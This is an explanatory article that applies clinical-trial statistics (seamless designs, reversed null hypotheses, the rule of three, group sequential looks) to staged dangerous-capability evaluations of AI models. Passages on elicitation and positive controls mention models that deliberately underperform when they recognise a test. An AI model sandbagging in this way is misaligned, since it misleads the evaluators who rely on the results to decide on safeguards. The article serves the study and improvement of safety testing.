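# Adaptive seamless clinical trials as a model for staged dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

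## How drugs and AI models are tested in stages

An adaptive seamless clinical trial is a study of a new medicine in which researchers choose among several treatments and then test whether the chosen one works, without pausing to set up a second study. "Adaptive" means that the data gathered so far can change the rest of the study in ways the researchers planned in advance. The researchers also cap the probability that they will declare a useless drug effective, taking both the choice and the test into account.

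AI developers face a similar problem. Before releasing a new model, they test it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems. They test in stages, running cheap automated tests on every model and reserving slow, expensive ones for models that seem to need them. They seldom calculate how often the whole sequence gives a wrong result. Medical statisticians have worked on that calculation for decades, and their trial designs may partly carry over to AI.

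### Phases, control arms and the gap

A drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people before it is approved. In phase I, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how the body handles it and how much of it people tolerate. In phase II, they give it to patients who have the disease, typically between several dozen and a few hundred, to find out whether it has any effect and at what dose. Researchers want a quick answer at this point, so they often measure something that shows up early. In a cancer trial, for example, they may track whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to observe. Phase III is meant to confirm the drug's effect in hundreds or thousands of patients, using an outcome that matters to them directly. Regulators rely on this phase when they decide whether to license the drug.

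An arm is one of the options that researchers compare in a trial, for example one dose of the drug. Phase III trials nearly always include a control arm, whose patients receive a placebo or the existing standard treatment. Without it, the results would be hard to interpret, because many patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. Researchers assign patients to arms at random, so the groups differ only by chance and in their treatment. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment is the remaining explanation.

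A drug programme usually stalls between phase II and phase III. The company analyses the phase II data, chooses a dose, writes a new protocol (the document that sets out how the trial will run), applies to ethics committees, signs contracts with hospitals and starts recruiting new patients. This can take many months. It also wastes information, because the phase III analysis leaves out the phase II patients who took the chosen dose, even though they had the same disease.

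A seamless phase II/III design combines both phases in one trial. In the first stage, patients receive one of several doses or the control treatment. At an interim analysis, a planned look at the data collected so far, the researchers drop the doses that look unpromising. In the second stage, new patients receive the remaining dose or the control.

Such trials come in two kinds, which differ in how they use the first-stage data. In an operationally seamless trial, one protocol covers both stages and hospitals recruit throughout, but the researchers analyse the stages separately and base the final test only on second-stage patients. This removes the gap between stages while keeping the statistics of an ordinary phase III trial. In an inferentially seamless trial, the final test includes patients from both stages, so the trial can need many fewer patients. However, the researchers chose the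 dose because its first-stage results looked good, which makes those results a biased measure of its effect.

### Error rates in a small trial

An invented trial shows how large that difficulty can be. Suppose half of all patients with some illness recover untreated, and doctors know this figure well enough that the trial needs no control arm. The researchers give the drug to 20 patients. Their null hypothesis, the claim they try to refute, is that the drug does nothing, so each patient still has a 50% chance of recovery. They decide in advance to reject the null hypothesis if at least 15 of the 20 recover.

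If the drug is useless, the chance that 15 or more patients will still recover is 2.1%, the same as the chance of getting 15 or more heads in 20 coin tosses. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, so this trial's type I error rate is 2.1%. For confirmatory trials, regulators commonly accept a rate of 2.5% for errors that favour the drug. If the drug instead raises the recovery rate to 80%, the chance of at least 15 recoveries is also 80%, so the researchers would miss such a drug one time in five. That 80% chance is the trial's power, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true.

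Now suppose they test four doses at once, with 20 patients on each, and all four are useless. Each group has a 2.1% chance of reaching 15 recoveries, so the chance that at least one group does is 1 − (1 − 0.021)⁴, or about 8%. This is the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one type I error among several tests. A researcher who picks the best-looking dose and tests it on the same patients against the old threshold of 15 has the same error rate, because the best group reaches 15 whenever any group does. An inferentially seamless trial has a milder form of this problem, because it combines new patients with first-stage patients, whose results determined the choice of dose.

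The researchers could raise the threshold to 16 recoveries. This would lower the familywise error rate to 2.3%, but it would also lower the power to detect a dose with an 80% recovery rate from 80% to 63%. To restore that power, they would need more patients or a more efficient design.

### How developers stage their tests

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they would require stronger safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached a threshold. The best starting point for understanding common industry practice is *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. It describes three types of assessment in order of increasing cost.

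A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on, for example, biology benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions), the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment starts with experts' views about what stops attackers. If they think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can supply that skill. In a threat simulation assessment, people carry out a harmless version of a substantial part of the attack. Novices work through the main steps with or without the model, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate. If the developer assigns access to the model at random, the assessment is an uplift trial, which closely resembles a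 clinical trial. In some uplift trials, novices have worked in real laboratories.

For models behind the frontier, the Frontier Model Forum expects the relative assessment will usually be enough. If it is not, developers do a bottleneck assessment, and if no bottleneck seems to remain, they run a threat simulation. The Forum presents this order as a conceptual framework and says developers often run the types in parallel or go back and forth between them. Developers may also start with a subset of a benchmark and run the full set only if the early scores come close to a level of concern. This is effectively an interim analysis, as in a clinical trial, but in its account the Forum does not specify how close the scores must be or an error rate for stopping at the subset.

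Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had the most explicit trigger for moving from one stage to the next. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from May of that year, a preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it met either of two conditions. The first was an improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant domains at least as large as Anthropic would get by training the older model with four times the computing power (a fourfold increase in "effective compute"). The second was that six months' worth of progress had accumulated in fine-tuning and other forms of elicitation. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps) and fine-tuning to bring out what a model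 can do. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no way to measure such progress directly. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

For the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to catastrophe and run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills, and forecast informally how much results might improve before the next round. The company aimed to finish within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If the staff could not make the case that it was, the company would treat the model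 as having crossed the threshold.

The preliminary assessment was useful as a screen because it compared each new model with the last one to undergo the full assessment, so small gains added up. If two successive models each doubled effective compute, the second would trigger a full assessment. The weakness was that the comparison didn't account for how close the older model already was to the threshold. If that model was just below it, a gain well short of fourfold might have been enough to cross it. Anthropic had recognized this problem and allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase when a model was barely below a threshold.

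Anthropic has since dropped this two-step assessment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, mentions it only in the list of past changes. The company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic therefore still compares new models with earlier ones, but uses judgement instead of the factor of four. It explains that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It began moving this way in October 2024, when it stopped relying on prespecified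 evaluations because they might miss new risks or prove too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. These reasons are sensible, but nobody can calculate the error rate of a procedure whose steps are not yet fixed.

OpenAI has kept more of the two-stage form. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the first stage consists of "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests that every covered model must undergo before deployment. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or call for a "Deep Dive", which may involve red-teaming by human experts, studies in biological laboratories or other resource-intensive work. OpenAI wants evaluations with high precision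 (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), but it sets no figure for either. The group also weighs all the evidence, so a score above or below an indicative threshold does not determine its decision.

OpenAI assessed the cyber capabilities of its model Astra in stages in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment, it could not rule out that the upcoming model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acted before it was certain, extending its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and requiring its strictest security for work involving the model. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold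 on August 18. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), on September 1, that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed there. The company had therefore restricted and delayed work on Astra because of a provisional finding, which the second stage confirmed 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI has also announced that it will extend the framework itself, so the procedure of 2025 may not last.

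Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, every new frontier model goes through a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external deployment, apart from some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Staff assess later versions of the same model in stages. They first check whether a version has materially gained in capability, looking at its size, origins and general benchmark scores. They may then run light versions of their "early warning evaluations" to confirm that it remains below the relevant capability levels. They repeat the full assessment only if the gain could undermine the earlier grounds for accepting the model's risks.

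Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" some way below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the danger still looks distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. A trial statistician would want to know the rule for moving the threshold before seeing any results, because a threshold that moves after a model has reached it no longer has a definite error rate.

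All three companies' triggers compare a measured score with a fixed number or a judgement, without allowing for the score's margin of error. A model whose true gain is fourfold may score 3.7 in one test and 4.3 in another. The Frontier Model Forum does advise developers to account for statistical uncertainty, and to give threat simulations enough power to detect a meaningful effect. Clinical trial design was developed to answer questions like how a trigger should allow for that uncertainty.

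### Tiered testing under European law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator's measures to be proportionate, meaning that each must suit its aim, have no lighter alternative that works as well, and impose a burden that does not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) applies this requirement to model testing. The article grew out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office but was written in a personal capacity.

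Mougan and colleagues picture each evaluation as a point on a graph of burden against effectiveness. An evaluation counts as necessary only if no other gives as much information for less burden, which leaves a frontier of candidates ranging from crude, low-burden tests to informative, high-burden ones. They suggest choosing among these in tiers, starting with static prompts or multiple-choice tests. A model that fails simplified tasks "convincingly and unambiguously" is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, so testing may end there. If the results are inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or there are signs of higher risk, evaluators move to realistic tasks with longer run times and access to tools. They continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk.

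In the worked example, a malicious user wants an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval serves as the screening test. It is cheap to run and gives the model specific segments of code with planted flaws. Because the model gets so much help, failing is much more informative than passing. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and covers more kinds of task, so evaluators can see where in an attack a model fails, but it requires setting up several interlocking systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and the most realistic tasks, from discovery to exploitation. It appears to be the most expensive of the three, but its larger number of test cases makes its results more statistically reliable. A regulator might ask for HonestCyberEval by default, and for one of the others where there are signs of higher risk.

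Mougan and colleagues offer this scheme as an illustration and report no model's results under it. They do not quantify "sufficient confidence", and they list the minimum information an evaluation must yield as an open research problem. The scheme also assumes that failure at an easy task rules out success at a hard one, which holds only if the failure reflects a lack of ability. A model may also fail because it refuses the task, because the evaluators prompted it badly, or because it underperforms on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers about refusals and deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A frontier model like Astra, by contrast, would presumably pass an easy screen at once, so its evaluators could learn something only from the expensive tiers.

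European rules already include some staging of this sort. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Mougan and colleagues point out that the Code's Measure 1.2 makes more extensive evaluations depend on the results of "lighter-touch" ones.

### Matching the parts

Drug testing and AI testing both start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones, but stopping early has opposite results. A drug that does poorly in phase II is dropped, and patients never receive it. When a model shows little dangerous capability on a first screen, testing also stops, but the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. A useless drug therefore reaches patients only if both phases wrongly pass it, while a dangerous model can be released with ordinary safeguards if a single stage misses the danger.

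Testing in stages increases false clearances, in which a model at or above a threshold is declared below it, because a dangerous model can be wrongly passed at any stage. In a hypothetical example, a screen wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models, and the full assessment wrongly passes 5% of those that reach it. Together they pass 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5%. False alarms, in which a harmless model is declared dangerous, become rarer with each stage because the model must look dangerous every time. If the screen in the same example flags 30% of harmless models and the full assessment wrongly confirms 10% of those, only 3% end up with safeguards they did not need. Developers who run their evaluations in parallel, and clear a model only when every result is reassuring, get fewer false clearances but more false alarms.

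Applying trial design to AI evaluations requires deciding what corresponds to a patient. The natural choice is a single attempt by the model at a single task, which succeeds or fails much as a patient recovers or does not. However, all the attempts come from one model, and several may be at the same task, so a hundred attempts can provide much less information than a hundred separate patients.

Evaluators can reasonably treat elicitation methods as trial arms, trying several prompts or sets of tools on some of the tasks, dropping the weak ones and spending the rest of the budget on the strongest. They have an advantage over doctors, who can rarely give the same patient every treatment from the same starting point, because a model can attempt the same task afresh under every method. But while doctors want the treatment that helps patients most compared with a control, evaluators want to know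 the most that any attacker could get out of the model, including by methods the evaluators have not thought of.

A test score corresponds to a trial's endpoint, the outcome that researchers measure in each patient. How closely it corresponds depends on the test. A benchmark score is a proxy for the ability to cause harm, roughly as tumour shrinkage is a proxy for survival, and it can mislead in the same way. The success rate of novices in a threat simulation is a much closer measure of that ability. Uplift trials also fix the first mismatch, because their participants are people, who can be randomly assigned to an arm as patients are.

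The table lists these pairs and several others. The pairing is an extrapolation from medicine, and only the uplift trial uses the structure of a clinical trial, with randomised participants and a control arm.

| In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | AI model | Fair. New tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable after the test. |
| Patient | One attempt at one task | **Bad.** All attempts come from one model, and many may share a task. |
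| Patient | Participant in an uplift trial | Good. |
| Arm | Elicitation method | Fair. Evaluators want the most that any method could bring out, including methods they have not tried. |
| Control arm | Older model already judged safe | **Bad.** The comparison shows which model is stronger, and leaves open how far either lies from the threshold. |
| Control arm | People working without the model | Good. |
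| Endpoint | Benchmark score | **Bad.** The score is a stand-in for the ability to cause harm. |
| Endpoint | Novices' success rate in a threat simulation | Fair. The simulation covers part of an attack, in harmless form. |
| Interim analysis | Decision whether to go on to costlier tests | Fair. The timing matches, but developers seldom state an error rate. |
| Protocol | Safety framework and test plan | **Bad** where the developer leaves the choice of tests open. |
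| Regulator who licenses the drug | Developer's own leadership | **Bad.** The company that made the model usually also decides whether it is safe to release. |

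## Whether to test for danger or for its absence

A drug trial's null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so weak evidence keeps the drug off the market. If evaluators likewise start by assuming that an AI model has no dangerous capability, weak evidence won't overturn that assumption, and the developer releases the model. To be as cautious as a drug trial, they have to reverse the null hypothesis and assume the model has the capability until the evidence shows otherwise.

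### Presuming danger

For a safety clearance, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the capability threshold. Evaluators clear the model only if its results would be improbable under that assumption. A type I error is a false clearance, and evaluators fix its maximum rate, called alpha, in advance. Power is the probability of clearing a model that is safe. Under the opposite null, that the model is below the threshold, a type I error would be a false alarm and missing a danger would be a type II error. Trial designers usually tolerate a type II error rate, called beta, of 10% or 20%.

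Medicine already uses this design in non-inferiority trials. Suppose the standard antibiotic for some infection cures 85% of patients, and a new one has fewer side effects. Doctors would accept a slightly lower cure rate, so the researchers set a margin of, say, 10 percentage points. Their null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least that margin, and they recommend the drug only if they can reject that hypothesis. In an AI evaluation, the capability threshold corresponds to the margin. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand how much harm would be too much, and that number can't be derived from statistics.

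A well-known weakness of non-inferiority trials is that sloppy work helps the drug pass. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the groups look alike, and an inferior drug can seem as good as the standard one. In an ordinary trial, sloppy work tends to hide a real effect, so researchers hoping for a positive result have a reason to be careful. Safety clearances have the same weakness as non-inferiority trials, because poor prompts or a broken tool lower a model's success rate and make it look safe. Reversing the null hypothesis protects against too little data, but not against weak elicitation.

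Anthropic's May 2025 policy also treated a model as past a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. If it could not, it would apply its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards and check whether the model needed the next level up as well. Anthropic foresaw that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy did not set an alpha, so it did not limit how often dangerous models could be wrongly cleared.

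*Noisy but Valid* (2026) also presents a formal test with this null. The type I error is certifying an unsafe language model, and the test allows for a judge that sometimes misgrades the model's outputs. In experiments, the rate of false certification stayed below 5% even when the judge's false-positive rate was 70%. The unreliable judge reduced the test's power, so safe models failed certification more often.

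### A test of 30 tasks

To illustrate these error rates, suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it succeeds at 20% or more of a certain kind of task, and clearly safe if it succeeds at 5%. Evaluators give the model 30 tasks, one attempt each, and clear it if it succeeds at two or fewer. Assume for now that the tasks are independent, so success at one does not change the chance of success at another, although real tasks often come in clusters.

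If the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* successes is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 30, times *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)³⁰⁻ᵏ. For a model exactly at the threshold, with *p* = 0.2:

- no successes: 0.8³⁰ = 0.12%
- one success: 30 × 0.2 × 0.8²⁹ = 0.93%
- two successes: 435 × 0.2² × 0.8²⁸ = 3.37%

These add up to a false clearance rate of 4.4%. More capable models pass less often, so this is the worst case. The same sum with *p* = 0.05 gives an 81.2% probability of clearing the clearly safe model.

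Changing the number of permitted successes reduces one error but increases the other. If evaluators allowed three, they would clear a model at the threshold 12.3% of the time. If they allowed only one, that figure would drop to 1.1%, but they would clear the safe model only 55% of the time.

The simplest rule is to clear a model only if it never succeeds. A model with success rate *p* fails all *n* tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given success rate with 95% confidence, evaluators need enough tasks to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes 14 straight failures for a success rate of 20%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Doctors use the rule for side effects. If none of 300 patients has liver failure, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

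A 14-task test with no successes allowed has the same 4.4% rate of false clearance as the 30-task test, but it clears the clearly safe model only 49% of the time, because even that model often succeeds on at least one task. The 16 extra tasks in the longer test therefore increase its power, which is the chance of clearing a model that is clearly safe.

Ruling out rare behaviour takes far more data. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks, which measure how often a model produces harmful outputs. To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, evaluators need 299 prompts if the harm rate of concern is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, has 313 prompts, so a model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful outputs on it 73% of the time. Kaur suggests that developers report what a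 clean result establishes. For example, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts means, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%.

### Several domains at once

Developers usually test for several dangers. Suppose they test for four, perhaps biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, with an independent 30-task test for each. The right correction for multiple tests depends on what the evaluators want to conclude.

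Raising an alarm when any test is positive means testing the null hypothesis that the model is below the threshold in every domain, which statisticians call a union-intersection test. As with the four drug doses, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test, and four independent tests at 5% each have a familywise error rate of 18.5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by four and runs each test at 1.25%. Closed testing is a more efficient alternative.

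In the running example, showing that a model is at or above the 20% threshold in one domain takes 11 successes out of 30. A model just below the threshold has a 2.6% chance of getting at least 11 successes and a 6.1% chance of getting at least 10, which is too high. With four domains, the risk of a false alarm under the 11-success rule can be as high as 9.9%. Requiring 12 successes lowers that maximum to 3.7%.

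If evaluators instead want to declare the model safe in all four domains, the null hypothesis is that it is dangerous in at least one. They must reject the hypothesis of danger in every domain, which makes this an intersection-union test. Each domain's test can use the full alpha, with no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the model is dangerous only in cyber. Evaluators would clear it overall only if they wrongly cleared it on the cyber test, which happens at most 4.4% of the time, whatever the other three tests find.

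The drawback is that safe models often fail to be cleared. A model with a 5% success rate in all four domains has to pass four tests, and its chance of doing so is 0.812⁴, or 43.5%. With ten domains it would be 12.5%. Evaluators can recover the lost power by using more tasks. If they use 50 tasks per domain and allow up to five successes, the rate of false clearance is 4.8% and the safe model passes all four tests 86% of the time, but the total rises from 120 tasks to 200.

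A developer can partly avoid this problem by deciding on safeguards separately for each domain. If a model passes the biology test but not the cyber test, it may need only stronger cyber safeguards. But the problem can recur within a single domain. OpenAI gives a model its "Critical" cyber rating if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Evidence of either ability is enough to assign the rating, but a developer has to rule out both to show that it doesn't apply.

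### What successes and failures prove

It usually takes much less evidence to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. If a model's success rate were below 20%, it would succeed at two tasks out of two less than 4% of the time. Two successes in a row can therefore establish that the rate is at least 20%, while ruling out a rate that high takes 14 straight failures. For a rate of at least 1%, one success is enough to establish it, but ruling it out takes 299 straight failures.

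The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a clear example on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that models try to break into. AISI planted a weakness in its earlier ranges but not in this one. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started with network access but no login credentials for the simulated company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of its research domain. AISI gave them the objective and no further guidance.

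*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above 78%. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

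The successes are still specific to the test. Zorz lists several conditions that made the attack easier: no human or AI defenders responded to it, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results show that the models can break into this network unaided, but not how they would do against an organisation whose security team was trying to stop them.

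GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support a narrower conclusion, because Sol might have succeeded with more help. AISI noted that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve results. More failures under the same setup would make the estimate of Sol's success rate more precise, but only for that setup. For this reason, Anthropic's 2025 policy required testing on models that had not had the kind of safety training that might hide their abilities. It also required at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve tool use, and told evaluators to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model.

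Evaluators can measure how good their elicitation is by trying it on a positive control, a model that they know has the capability. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because the campaign fails against 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur says laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report the success rate. If the new model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test and the positive control does not, the control makes the elicitation look better than it is.

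A single success can prove that a model is able to do a task, but it can also be evidence against danger, because many thresholds concern how often the model succeeds. In the 30-task example, exactly one success is over 36 times as likely from a model with a 5% success rate as from one with a 20% rate. Kaur finds the same pattern in benchmarks. At a harm rate of 1%, evaluators would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so only one is mildly reassuring. For much rarer harms, one harmful output is far more informative than a clean result.

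### The zone of ambiguity

Evaluators can test both nulls on the same 30 tasks. With two or fewer successes, they reject the null that the model is at or above the threshold. With 11 or more, they reject the null that it is below, and with three to ten, they can reject neither. Running both tests requires no correction, because only one of the nulls can be true. The table shows how often each outcome occurs for models of different ability.

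| True success rate | Cleared (0–2 successes) | Unresolved (3–10) | Shown to be dangerous (11 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 19% | under 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 59% | under 1% |
| 20% (the threshold) | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 30% | under 1% | 73% | 27% |
| 40% | under 1% | 29% | 71% |

The unresolved region is wide. Even a model whose success rate is half the threshold falls in it more often than not. Adding tasks would narrow the region, but a model very close to the threshold will remain unresolved in any test of reasonable size.

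Anthropic ran into this problem in practice. When it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it (Anthropic, 2026). In its main example, biology, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time the study finished.

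Only part of this ambiguity resembles the middle column of the table, because a larger sample reduces only the uncertainty from chance. Anthropic could not use one to learn how well a biology quiz predicts a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, and a slow study can be out of date however many people take part. In the meantime, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, in line with its rule of presuming danger.

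### Setting error rates by their costs

The 5% limit on false clearance is a convention, and it is better to start from the harm each error would do. Kaur derives a rule from *L*, the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from delaying a safe one, and *O*, the odds before testing that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model has the lower expected harm only if the test result multiplies those odds by 1/(*L* × *O*) or less.

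The rule is surprisingly strict in the 30-task example. Suppose for simplicity that the model's success rate must be either 20%, which is dangerous, or 5%, which is safe. A dangerous model has a 3.4% chance of exactly two successes and a safe model has a 25.9% chance, so two successes cut the odds of danger by a factor of 7.7. One success cuts them by a factor of 36, and none by a factor of 173. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the odds of danger start out even, evaluators need to cut those odds by a factor of at least 100. They should therefore clear the model only if it fails every task, but a safe model would do so only 21% of the time.

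The evaluators could restore the power by running 73 tasks and allowing five successes. The safe model would then pass 84% of the time, and the false-clearance rate would be 0.17%. If the evaluators also want a good chance of clearing a safe model, the conventional 5% is about 30 times too lenient for these losses and odds.

The original rule can still be right for a less worrying model. If evidence from similar models puts the odds of danger at 1 to 20, reducing those odds by a factor of five is enough. Two successes do this, but three reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.6, which is not enough.

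Alpha should therefore be smaller when a false clearance would do more damage or when danger is more likely to begin with. Beta should depend on the harm done by false alarms, which delay products, take up staff time, and lead to safeguards that block legitimate users. Once evaluators have fixed alpha, they can lower beta by adding tasks, as long as the reduction in false alarms justifies the extra testing. Nobody can estimate the damage from a catastrophe precisely, but choosing an error rate implies some view of it.

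### The case for each default

The choice of null hypothesis matters most when evaluators have few data. Suppose they run only five tasks and set the danger threshold at a 20% success rate. If they presume danger and allow a 5% risk of false clearance, they cannot clear any model, because even a model at the threshold fails all five tasks 33% of the time. If they presume safety and allow a 5% risk of false alarm, they need four successes to declare danger, and a model that succeeds 40% of the time would go undetected 91% of the time.

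The best argument for presuming danger is that the developer runs most of the tests and gains from a release, so it could benefit from testing too little if safety were presumed. Presuming danger requires it to collect enough data before it can release a model with ordinary safeguards. It also puts an explicit limit on the chance of the more harmful error, which is clearing a dangerous model.

The main argument for presuming safety is that most models are well short of the frontier, and demanding strong proof that each one is safe would use up resources needed to evaluate more capable models. A presumption of danger can also stop being informative. Once models succeed at every quick test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators can no longer clear any of them, and the safeguards apply regardless of how dangerous each one is.

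Incentives can also work against a presumption of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A company in that position may be tempted to accept a weak case that its model is below a threshold. The presumption is easier to keep when the resulting safeguards are affordable, as Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards were.

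Presuming danger seems right when a developer is choosing its own safeguards, if it can afford them, but it is less useful for persuading others. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about biological risk made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, since it could show only that it had failed to rule the danger out. To make a stronger case, it would have needed to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the danger was absent. In the running example, a developer could release a model with ordinary safeguards after two or fewer successes and use 11 or more as evidence that others should act too. With three to 10 successes, it would apply stronger safeguards and might collect more data, though each further look at the results would give a dangerous model another chance to pass.

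## Stopping early without raising the error rate

Medical researchers often check a trial's results before it ends, because they may already have an answer. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a trial of the drug AZT in pregnant women with HIV. The researchers planned to study 636 mothers and their infants. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. If the drug caused that difference, continuing to give some mothers a placebo would lead to more infections that AZT could have prevented.

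In a group sequential design, researchers plan interim analyses, or looks. For each look, they set a boundary, which is how strong the evidence must be for them to stop and reject the null hypothesis. They choose the boundaries so that the type I error rate over the whole trial stays at the intended level.

### Why repeated looks inflate error

Statisticians often summarise a trial's result as a z-score, the observed effect divided by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, the z-score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis of no effect when the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

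If researchers apply a test at the 5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end, the chance of at least one false rejection is 8.3%. It would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, if the two results were independent, but they tend to agree because the final analysis includes the patients from the first half. With five equally spaced analyses, the chance is 14.2%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's finding that ten analyses raise the rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each analysis brings it back to 5%.

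Calculating these figures requires the joint distribution of the results at different looks. Suppose each patient provides an independent measurement with mean δ and variance 1, and the researchers plan to enrol *N* patients. After *n* patients, the sum of the measurements is *S*ₙ and the z-score is *S*ₙ/√*n*. The information fraction is *t* = *n*/*N*. Rescaling the sum gives *B*(*t*) = *S*ₙ/√*N*, which equals √*t* times the z-score. *B*(*t*) has mean θ*t* and variance *t*, where θ is the expected z-score at the end of the trial.

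The change from *B*(*t*) to *B*(1) depends only on patients who joined after the look, so it is independent of everything the researchers have seen so far. Because of this property, called independent increments, the covariance of *B*(*s*) and a later *B*(*t*) is the variance of *B*(*s*), which is *s*. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √(*s*/*t*) between the z-scores. For a halfway look and a final one, this is √½, or about 0.71.

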